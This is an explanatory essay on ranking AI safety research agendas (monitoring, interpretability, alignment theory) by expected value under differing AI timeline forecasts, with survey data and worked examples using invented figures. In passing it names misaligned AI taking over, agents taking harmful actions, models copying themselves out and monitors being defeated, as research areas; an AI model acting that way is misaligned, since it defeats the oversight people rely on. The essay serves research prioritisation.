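# Comparing AI Safety Research Agendas by Expected Value Under Uncertain Timelines

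## What ranking safety research by expected value involves

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. It consists of many research agendas, each with a stated problem, a method and an account of how success would reduce risk from AI. Funders and researchers cannot pursue every agenda, and one way to choose is to rank them by estimated expected value. The estimates are hard to make because nobody knows how soluble the problems are or when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress.

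Suppose a funder has 10 million dollars and three proposals. The first is for software that would monitor deployed AI agents and stop harmful actions. These agents carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The second is for interpretability research, which tries to read a model's internal workings instead of judging the model by its outputs alone. The third is for alignment theory, which is mathematical and conceptual research on how to give an AI system goals that stay in line with human intentions even as the system becomes far more capable. The monitoring software could be in use within two years, though it may fail against much stronger agents. The theory might still hold for those agents, but it could take more than a decade and may produce nothing useful. Interpretability probably lies somewhere between the two.

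### Expected value and marginal value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The figures below are invented and only illustrate this definition. One unit of value is a 0.01 percentage point reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe.

- Monitoring: 0.5 × 2 units + 0.5 × 0 units = 1.0 unit
- Alignment theory: 0.1 × 15 units + 0.9 × 0 units = 1.5 units

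Alignment theory ranks higher, although the funder would have a 90% chance of getting nothing for the money. Expected value does not reflect how widely the outcomes vary, so a funder who objects to that variation needs a different decision rule.

The outcomes in the sum have to be outcomes of this particular 10 million dollars. A field may have done a great deal of good in total while one more grant to it would change little, because other funders already pay for its best projects. What the funder needs is therefore marginal value, the value of one extra unit of money or labour, given what others already spend. A common shortcut splits it into three factors:

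value of an extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

In this formula, importance is the value of solving the whole problem. Tractability is how much a 1 percent increase in the field's spending raises the chance of solving the problem in time. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases that spending, so it is high where spending is low. Suppose, again with invented figures, that interpretability receives 200 million dollars a year and alignment theory 20 million. The funder's 10 million would increase spending on interpretability by 5 percent and on alignment theory by 50 percent. If the two were equally important and equally tractable, the money would do up to ten times as much good in alignment theory. The true ratio would be lower, since the last dollars of a 50 percent increase usually achieve less than the first.

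The shortcut can mislead, since a field may be small because able people tried it and found no way to make progress. A scorer who rewards low spending without checking tractability will overrate such a field. Neglectedness also changes over time. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects AI safety and governance to become less neglected, which adds to the value of direct work now.

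### How far informed forecasts differ

In AI safety, "timelines" means a probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. Ord's distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. He counts AI as transformative when it is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with human ones) and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

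Ord compares this with the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is prominent among those who expect transformative AI soon. Kokotajlo forecasts when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such an AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, so even this short forecast leaves a 10% chance that the wait exceeds about 25 years.

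Experts outside that circle give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts that a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on other forecasting questions) made in April and May 2026. The panel used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), under which a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Because these dates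 are conditional, the experts' figures imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% times 50%).

Part of the gap comes from which event researchers are asked to forecast. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers about two events that sound nearly the same. According to Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, they gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the 50% point for the full automation of all occupations at 2116, 69 years later.

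Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts several milestones separately. The earliest is the Automated Coder, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a podcast interview recorded in late July, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he put his median for the full automation of AI research and development at the end of 2028.

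In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. Extrapolations from AI companies' revenue and from the length of coding tasks that models can complete gave similar dates. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, still thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, partly to allow for errors that nobody had thought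 of. All these figures assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, so a funder who expects regulation to slow it should use later dates.

Several forecasters have since moved their dates closer. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI in two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The AI Futures Project published a further update in November, after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported on the pace of progress inside the AI company Anthropic. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi disagrees with the project and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027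 somewhat below 50%, which implies that the project puts it at 50% or more. A Japanese report, HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), says that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, sees a chance of about one in three that an AI strong enough to overthrow governments will appear within a year if the present pace continues. Christiano relies partly on METR's estimate of the acceleration, and the same report notes that METR could not publish some of the data behind that estimate.

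The forecasters' recent record gives some reason to favour the earlier dates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it too, but by less. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. He notes, however, that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Ord's threshold and the Forecasting Research Institute's both concern what AI can do across the economy or to civilisation, so faster progress than expected on benchmarks is only partial evidence that those thresholds are near.

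### Risk and deep uncertainty

Ranking safety agendas involves deep uncertainty, where informed people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. A bet on a fair die involves only ordinary risk. Everyone who understands dice agrees that each face has a probability of one in six, which makes the average roll 3.5, and two people who reach different answers can find the mistake. There is no comparable way to settle a dispute between people whose median AI timelines are 2030 and 2050.

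The forecasts above show that people disagree over probabilities. They also disagree over models, drawing different conclusions from the same measurements. METR (2025) reported that some experts expect AI that can automate AI research to speed up progress enough to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effect would be so dramatic. To locate the disagreement, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. With so few respondents, the survey was better suited to identifying the points in dispute than to settling them. Two funders who agree on every date may still value outcomes differently, for example in how much weight they give human extinction compared with a lasting dictatorship that uses AI to hold power.

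Ord responds by adopting a broad distribution that gives weight to many informed views. He suggests that a mixture of three published forecasts by people who disagree would be a reasonable choice. The mixture provides the probabilities needed to compute an expected value, but they aren't known the way a die's are, since someone still has to choose the weights. A funder who trusts Kokotajlo twice as much as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel will get different numbers from one who does the reverse. An expected value under deep uncertainty always depends on choices like these.

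### Why the date matters more here than elsewhere

Much AI safety research has a deadline, whereas most other research keeps some of its value when it is delayed. A cancer drug that arrives ten years late still helps patients who fall ill afterwards. But a method for aligning powerful AI has to exist before people build and deploy the AI, and if a misaligned system has already taken control, a later proof of how to prevent this may be worth nothing. Ord chose his threshold because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be badly disrupted.

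He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to go from plan to influence. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within that time at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, which has a median of 2030, it would keep less than half.

The same discount can reverse a ranking. Suppose that the monitoring grant from the invented calculation pays off in 2028 and the alignment theory grant in 2038, and that a result which comes after the forecast event is worth nothing. Multiplying each expected value by the chance that the result comes in time gives these approximate figures:

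| Forecast used | Monitoring | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Kokotajlo, as Forethought reports him | about 0.7 | under 0.4 |
| Ord, in Forethought | at least 0.9 | about 0.75 |
| Experts of the Forecasting Research Institute | close to 1.0 | at least 1.2 |

Monitoring has a higher expected value than alignment theory under Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts but a lower one under the panel's, even though the research is the same in every row. The comparison is crude, since the three forecasts concern different events and a late result may keep some value, for instance if people remain in control and can still correct the systems they have built. It also treats successes in 2028 and 2038 as equally useful on every timeline, which is disputable.

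### Who ranks agendas, and what happens without a ranking

Philanthropic funders rank agendas when they choose among grant applications. Government and independent research institutes do so when they set a programme for the next few years, as do safety teams inside AI companies when they divide staff and computing time. Individual researchers also rank agendas, with smaller budgets and often higher personal stakes. A doctoral student who picks alignment theory, for example, commits several years to one of the agendas in the table above. Many of these people never write down a number, but their choices still imply one, because someone who pays for interpretability and turns down monitoring has acted as though interpretability were worth more.

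A funder who thinks the inputs are too uncertain to justify any ranking still has to decide what to do with the 10 million dollars. The funder might divide it equally, which is right only under particular assumptions about marginal value, give it to whichever team applies first or has the best connections, or keep it until the forecasts converge. Ord argues against waiting because the uncertainty is unlikely to lift until the events are already happening, when only hasty and blunt responses remain. On Kokotajlo's figures, a funder who holds the money until the present US presidential term ends in January 2029 runs a 28% risk that transformative AI arrives before the first grant goes out.

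## Settling what is scored before scoring begins

A funder with 10 million dollars who asks two advisers to score monitoring, interpretability and alignment theory may get opposite rankings, even if the advisers agree on every fact. One may have pictured a two-year grant and the other a ten-year programme. To avoid this, the funder has to settle six things first:

- whose resources the ranking will direct, such as a foundation's grants, an AI company's staff or one researcher's career
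- how much money or labour is available
- the period in which the work has to produce results
- the harm that the research should make less likely
- the alternative use of the same resources
- how finely to divide the field into agendas

Each choice about what to score can determine which agenda ranks first. A 2025 expert survey stated several of its choices, so readers can use its published figures to check what happens when those choices change.

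### The 2025 expert survey

In *Expert Survey*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked areas of technical research. They divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and left out governance and policy. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors on papers that exemplified each area, and 53 replied. About half of those who gave their background worked in academia, and 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main field.

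Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas in them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements.

- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than 10 billion dollars of economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an additional 10 million dollars over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

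O'Brien and colleagues multiplied an area's average importance by its average tractability and called the product its "promise", with a maximum of 25. These were the top five:

| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence: forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests of whether AI helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
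| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Most of the top places went to research that measures or watches AI systems. The general theory of deep learning came near the bottom.

The survey's "tractability" already partly reflects neglectedness, because what an extra 10 million dollars achieves depends partly on how much others spend. A funder who multiplied promise by a separate neglectedness score would count part of neglectedness twice.

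O'Brien and colleagues ranked only 76 of the 105 areas because they dropped those with fewer than three ratings on either statement. This removed every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. It also removed tests of AI's ability to automate AI research, an ability on which several of the shortest timelines depend. An area's absence from the ranking is therefore not evidence that experts had a low opinion of it.

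### How much money, whose, and for how long

Nine areas had high importance scores and much lower tractability scores. Most concern the security of AI systems and the computers they run on.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Mechanistic understanding of how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
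| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones) | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

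The budget raters have in mind can change an area's rank. If they had considered a much larger sum for access control and their average tractability rating had risen to 4.5, the area's promise would be about 21.4, and it would rank first instead of 44th. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes lasting two to five years for AI-specific cybersecurity and infrastructure security, so their own advice changes with the budget.

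Who owns the resources matters for similar reasons. An outside foundation can pay for research on access control, but it cannot decide who may open an AI company's files. The company can change its own rules and systems directly. A security team at the company that copied the foundation's tractability scores could easily undervalue some of the most useful work available to it.

The two-year window lowers the scores of slow agendas even when experts expect them to succeed. A researcher who is sure that eliciting latent knowledge can be solved in eight years, but expects the first two to go mostly on failed attempts, has to disagree with the tractability statement. If a ten-year window raised the area's average tractability from 3.25 to 4.25, its promise would rise from 13.81 to 18.06 and its rank from 39th to about ninth. Requiring measurable progress may lower the scores further, since early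 theoretical work often produces clearer questions before it produces anything a funder can measure. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions, which they chose to help with near-term funding decisions, may disadvantage long-term work.

The window doesn't explain every low score for theory. The importance statement has no deadline, because respondents rate it on the assumption that the problem has been solved. Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, is close to the alignment theory in the funder's third proposal. It came 59th, with scores of 3.55 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. Raising its tractability to 4.25 would lift it only to about 28th, so much of its low rank comes from doubts about how far a solution would reduce severe harm.

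A funding period also differs from a deadline for results. The survey's respondents judged whether two years of funding would bring progress, but they were not asked whether it would arrive before transformative AI. Those two years end in early 2027, so a funder deciding now needs new ratings for a new period.

### Which harm counts

The survey's threshold of 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars puts a serious industrial accident in the same class as human extinction. Respondents could fully agree that an area would reduce "severe harm" while thinking only of accidents. A funder who cares mainly about extinction or a permanent loss of human control therefore cannot tell from the scores which areas would most reduce those risks.

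Another difficulty is that respondents rated their agreement that the reduction in risk would be significant, not the size of the reduction. Someone certain of a modest but significant benefit would answer 5, while someone who saw a 40% chance of an enormous benefit might answer 2 or 3, even though that chance could have the higher expected value.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about risks but did not rank research. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the survey defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. Its threshold for deaths is 10,000 times that of the 2025 survey, but its threshold for financial losses is only 10 times as high. The choice of definition therefore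 affects both how bad an event must be to count and how much weight economic damage gets relative to deaths.

The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome on current trajectories. With cost-effective mitigations, the number fell to five. Their five leading sources of severe harm included competition between AI developers or states, and the centralisation of power. The 2025 survey offers little help with either, because O'Brien and colleagues had excluded governance research and their one area devoted to power concentration was among those with too few ratings. A funder who starts with this list of harms would need to score agendas that were not in the earlier ranking.

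### How finely to divide the field

The funder was considering "interpretability" as one proposal, but the survey divided it into six areas concerned with interpreting or explaining models, which ranked 13th, 29th, 40th, 50th, 55th and 60th. Validating and applying interpretability methods scored highest of the six. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, scored lowest. The average promise of the six is about 13.5, which would put a single interpretability agenda around 43rd.

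A broad agenda hides good projects among weaker ones, while a fine division can exaggerate the lead of a research style that happens to have many entries. For example, six of the survey's top ten areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities. If a funder treated those six as one agenda, other kinds of work would move up the ranking. Respondents also proposed 16 research directions that the survey's 105 areas did not cover.

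A reasonable rule is to divide the field at the level where the funder allocates money. If the funder can choose between teams working on circuit analysis and teams working on applied interpretability, the two should have separate scores. If the money goes to an institute that will divide it internally, the institute's expected mix of projects is the better unit to score. The drawback of finer division is that the same number of experts must judge more options.

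### How secure the first place is

With 53 respondents and 105 areas, many averages rest on a handful of people. All three experts who rated the importance of forecasting emergence gave it a 5. Had one of them chosen 4, its importance would have been 14/3, or about 4.67, and its promise would have changed as follows:

5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25

4.67 × 4.25 ≈ 19.8

Emergence would have fallen from first to third, behind the CBRN tests and the tests for deception. If one tractability rater had scored it one point lower, it would also have come third, with a promise of 20.0. With both changes, it would have come fifth.

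The CBRN tests also rest on three ratings for each statement. If one rater had scored their importance a point higher, their promise would have risen to 21.67 and they would have ranked first. Agent monitoring had nine ratings for each statement, so a one-point drop from one importance rater would have lowered its promise only to about 19.2 and left it in fourth place.

These figures cannot establish a firm order among the top three, let alone justify giving all the money to the winner. Different people rated different areas, so a high average may reflect three generous raters. Experts may also favour their own fields, and the highest of many uncertain scores is likely to be too high. The broad gap between tests and deep learning theory is harder to overturn. Optimisation and loss landscape analysis, which studies how training finds its solutions, came last with a promise score of 4.67 and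 would still have come last if any single rating had been a point higher.

The published list of the 15 most promising areas also doesn't follow its stated rule. O'Brien and colleagues said that an area needed an average of at least 4 on both statements to qualify, but two areas on the list have tractability averages of 3.86 and 3.50. Applying the rule to their full results removes these two and adds pluralistic value alignment, which tries to accommodate several value systems at once, and an area on transparency and communication protocols. A funder who supported only the published list would miss these two qualifying areas.

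### What multiplying the ratings assumes

The five possible answers form an ordinal scale, meaning their order is known but the distances between them are not. Suppose two people answer "agree" about one area, while another area gets one "strongly agree" and one "neutral". Scored from 1 to 5, both areas average 4. This tie depends on treating the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", but the respondents never said the steps were equal.

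Multiplying scores also requires a scale with a meaningful zero, but the survey's scale starts at 1. If an area had an importance of 5 and its raters all strongly disagreed that 10 million dollars would bring progress, its promise would be 5 × 1 = 5, higher than the 4.67 of the lowest-ranked real area. An expected-value calculation would assign zero value to funding that achieves nothing, however important the problem.

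The numbering of the answers is also arbitrary. Numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would subtract one from every average before multiplication. Access control would then fall from 44th to 48th without any respondent changing an opinion, because the change lowers the scores of areas with one high and one low average more than those of balanced areas.

O'Brien and colleagues had a sensible reason for multiplying, since they wanted areas that did well on both statements. The product is a rough filter for choosing which areas to examine more closely. It does not show that an area scoring 20 is worth twice as much as one scoring 10, so it is not a sound basis for dividing a budget proportionally. To compute an expected value, scorers have to estimate quantities that can be meaningfully multiplied, such as the probability that a grant succeeds and the fall in catastrophic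 risk if it does.

### Two earlier units: dots and research years

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, used a simpler scale, rating 12 research problems from one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance meant how much substantial progress on a problem would reduce risk, and their concern was existential risk, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Neglectedness and tractability had roughly their usual meanings. They set no budget or period and called their table of ratings a rough sketch.

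They did not multiply the dots, which would have produced a four-way tie at 18 among honest AI, power aversion (discouraging models from seeking power), moral decision-making and machine learning for cyberdefence. Transparency, the problem closest to interpretability, would come last with 3 because it has three dots for importance but only one for each of the other factors. With so few possible scores, the table is useful for separating strong candidates from weak ones but not for ranking the leaders.

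In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, tried a more detailed unit. It commissioned models that measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a research scientist of average ability in the machine learning community who is at peak productivity, remains in AI and does the work now. The work must also be as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. A year of work by other researchers or on other topics counts for more or less than one QARY, depending on the scorer's weights.

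The Center applied this unit to field-building programmes, which draw people into safety research, and did not use it to rank research agendas. It estimated the QARYs that participants would produce with and without each programme, then divided the difference by the programme's cost. A competition to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off in a model, scored about 390 QARYs per million dollars. A social event at a machine learning conference scored 29,000, largely because it cost only 5,200 dollars and reached many people.

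How good a programme looks also depends on what the funder would otherwise pay for. The trojan competition appeared about 11 times as cost-effective as paying a PhD student to work on trojans for five years, but only a little over twice as cost-effective as paying a talented scientist for one year.

Research agendas enter the model through the relevance weight. The Center treated work on trojans as 10 times as relevant as work on adversarial robustness, and work on power aversion as 100 times as relevant. When it modelled a slightly cheaper version of the competition that focused on power aversion, the estimate rose from 390 to 9,900 QARYs per million dollars. These weights were judgements about which research matters most, so ranking agendas by QARYs would mostly reproduce those judgements. The unit is therefore far more useful for comparing ways to support an agenda than for choosing one.

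In the model, research also lost 20% of its value for each year of delay. At that rate, one research year now is worth about six research years eight years later. The Center argued that people who enter a small, growing field early have more influence because they can shape its direction. Others expect the best safety research to need more advanced models than exist today. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable with each year of delay, one research year now is worth only 0.23 of a research year eight years later. The choice of rate can change whether programmes for students, whose research comes later, score higher than programmes for working professionals.

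### Newer lists of priorities

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives a more recent ranking, limited to AI security. More than 20 experts in fields including cybersecurity, national security and governance picked the ten most important priorities and the ten most cost-effective ones. The importance list uses the experts' average rating of each area's significance. The cost-effectiveness list also accounts for the effort required and how far others already address the area. An important area that requires a lot of effort, or that many others already work on, can therefore appear only on the first list. The cost-effectiveness list is more useful to a funder with limited money, provided its assumptions about effort roughly fit the grant.

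*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) used a different process. To find points of broad agreement among diverse researchers, its organisers combined research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other sources, then revised the document using comments from a steering committee and conference participants. A process like this can identify work that few experts would object to, but it may leave out an agenda that some consider essential and others useless.

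In the 2025 survey, twelve people rated verifiable and robust AI architectures, which aim to make safety properties provable. The average importance rating was 3.92, close to "agree", but the ratings varied more than for any other area. A funder who saw only the average would not know that some experts had rejected the approach. Scorers should therefore decide in advance how to combine their opinions and keep the individual scores.

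### A template for scorers

The following sheet records these choices. The example answers are invented and use the funder with three proposals.

| Item | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who controls the resources, and what they can influence | A foundation with no access to AI companies' internal systems |
| Amount | The extra money or labour | 10 million dollars on top of current spending |
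| Period | When the work happens, and when its results stop being useful | Three years of grants from 2027; results must exist before transformative AI |
| Harm | The event to prevent, with a threshold | An AI catastrophe that kills over a million people or permanently ends human control |
| Unit | What one point of value means | A 0.01 percentage point fall in the probability of that catastrophe |
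| Alternative | What happens to the resources otherwise | The foundation keeps the money for a year |
| Division | The options that will receive separate scores | Monitoring, interpretability and alignment theory |
| Scorers | How many people score each option, and how to combine their answers | At least five per agenda; report the median and every individual score |

Every scorer should receive the completed sheet before seeing anyone else's scores. If the foundation later raises the budget to 50 million dollars, it should ask for new scores for all three agendas, because multiplying the old scores by five would ignore diminishing returns.

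## Building an expected-value estimate for each agenda

Once the foundation has filled in its scoring sheet, it can estimate what its $10 million would achieve in monitoring, interpretability or alignment theory. The estimate for each agenda adds up its value across timeline scenarios, each of which is a range of arrival dates for transformative AI treated as a single case.

expected value = sum over scenarios of (P × S × A × R × V)

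- P is the probability of the scenario.
- S is the extra chance, thanks to the extra money, that the research succeeds in time.
- A is the chance that AI developers adopt the result if the research succeeds.
- R is the fall in the probability of catastrophe if they adopt it.
- V is the value of the future thereby saved, relative to a standard future with a value of 1.

The factors multiply because a failure at any step leaves the grant with no effect. For example, a monitoring tool that works prevents nothing if no company installs it.

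The Global Priorities Project planned an early model of this kind to estimate the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety work under different scenarios. It expected direct safety work to be better if human-level AI came soon, and theory and capability building to matter more if human-level AI came late. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable projects, defended explicit models when it launched its Cross-Cause Fund in 2026. It argued that funders without such a model rely on intuition and the most salient considerations, which makes their choices hard to challenge. A written estimate may be just as wrong, but it lets critics identify which number is mistaken.

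### What goes into each factor

S is the chance of success with the grant minus the chance without it. If another funder would have funded the same team, S is close to zero however good the team is. Expert judgement and the record of similar research can inform estimates of S, provided the foundation first defines success. For monitoring, success might mean a tool that stops 99% of harmful actions by the most capable agents in use at the time.

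A depends on who has to adopt the result and what they would have to give up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the extreme example of building nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. The restriction would be safe, but stronger systems bring such large benefits that many developers would ignore it. Adoption also depends on whether decision-makers understand the problem. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2025) argues that a solution is unlikely to end up in deployed AI while the problem it addresses remains obscure. Interviews with safety teams and evidence of whether developers adopted earlier safety methods could help a scorer estimate A.

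R can't exceed the risk the agenda addresses. Suppose the probability of catastrophe in some scenario is 20%, half of this risk comes from deployed agents taking harmful actions, and good monitoring would stop 40% of those catastrophes. Then R is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Tests in which researchers try to defeat a monitor can help estimate the 40% figure, though results from today's agents may not carry over to much stronger ones.

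Estimating V requires assumptions about the far future. In the cross-cause model that Rethink Priorities described in 2023, the value of preventing extinction depended mostly on how long humanity would then survive and how fast it would expand into space, both of which the organisation regards as radically uncertain. A funder comparing safety agendas can often avoid the problem by setting V at 1 for every agenda, because a larger future would multiply all their values by the same factor.

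This shortcut fails if the agendas save different kinds of future. For example, *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* raises the possibility that future AI systems will have morally important interests, which would increase the potential harm of methods that keep AI under human control. A funder who takes this seriously might give monitoring a lower V than alignment theory.

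### Three agendas in three scenarios

The figures in this example are invented. Transformative AI arrives before 2030 in the short scenario, in the 2030s in the medium scenario, and in 2040 or later in the long scenario. One unit is still a fall of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe, here for each extra $10 million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion or so people alive, one unit would prevent about 800,000 deaths in expectation.

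| Agenda | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Alignment theory | 0 | 2 | 8 |

These scores replace the earlier figures of 1.0 for monitoring and 1.5 for theory, which did not distinguish between scenarios. Each cell is the product S × A × R × V, not yet weighted by the scenario's probability.

For monitoring in the short scenario, suppose the field already receives $100 million, so the grant increases its funding by 10 percent. If each 1 percent increase raises the chance of success in time by 0.2 percentage points, S is 0.02. Suppose also that the chance of adoption is 0.5, R is the 0.04 calculated above, and V is 1.

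0.02 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 1 = 0.0004

This is 0.04 percentage points, or 4 units. In the long scenario, the monitor faces much stronger agents and R is only 0.01, so the score falls to 1 unit. Alignment theory scores 0 units in the short scenario because it can't succeed in time. Its 8 units in the long scenario could come from an S of 0.02, an A of 0.4 and an R of 0.10.

The foundation now multiplies each cell by the probability of its scenario and adds across the row. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the sum for alignment theory is:

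0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.2 units

The same calculation under three forecasts produces three different winners.

| Forecast | Short / medium / long | Monitoring | Interpretability | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | **3.2** |
| Early | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | **2.8** | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Middle | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.2 | 2.4 | **2.9** | 2.6 |

Each forecast is defensible. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's median of late 2028 for the full automation of AI research could hold the early forecast. The balanced forecast has a median in the mid-2030s, between his dates and Ord's. The middle forecast is the same as the balanced one except that 10 percentage points of probability move from the long scenario to the medium one, which is enough to put interpretability ahead of alignment theory. These three forecasts don't cover the whole range of expert opinion. The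 Forecasting Research Institute's experts would put far more weight on the long scenario, and alignment theory would then lead by a wide margin.

### Common errors in the construction

**Using average value.** Suppose that each doubling of interpretability's yearly budget, from 12.5 million dollars to the current 200 million, removes 20 units of risk in the medium scenario. The four doublings remove 80 units, an average of 4 for every 10 million dollars of the current budget. But the next 10 million increases the budget by only 5 percent, about 0.07 of a doubling, and removes 1.4 units. If the 4 in the table were such an average, the correct entry would be 1.4. Interpretability's value under the middle forecast would then fall from 2.9 to 1.6, moving the agenda from first place to last. To avoid this error, Rethink Priorities estimates both the marginal cost-effectiveness of each fund it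 compares and how quickly that declines as the fund receives more money.

The 0.02 in the monitoring example already reflects the field's existing budget, as do the tractability ratings in the 2025 survey, so a separate neglectedness score would count that budget twice. Doubling alignment theory's value because few people fund it would raise it from 2.2 to 4.4 under the early forecast, well above monitoring's 2.8, even though nothing about the grant had changed.

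A funder who planned only for the median date in the balanced forecast would choose interpretability, because that date falls in the medium scenario, where interpretability scores 4 and the other two agendas score 2. But alignment theory has a higher expected value over all three scenarios, at 3.2 units compared with 2.8 for interpretability. Three quarters of alignment theory's value comes from the long scenario, which the funder ignored.

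**Treating agendas as independent.** Alignment theory might specify what goals a system should have, while developers need interpretability to check whether the system has them. Suppose theory is worth 12 units in the long scenario if interpretability succeeds and 2 if it fails. With a 60% chance that interpretability succeeds, theory's score is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8 units, as in the table. If other funders abandoned interpretability and its chance of success fell to 40%, theory's score would fall to 6 and its value under the balanced forecast would fall from 3.2 to 2.6, even though the theorists' own prospects had not changed. Funding interpretability is valuable partly because it makes theory more useful, so the foundation should also score combinations of the two.

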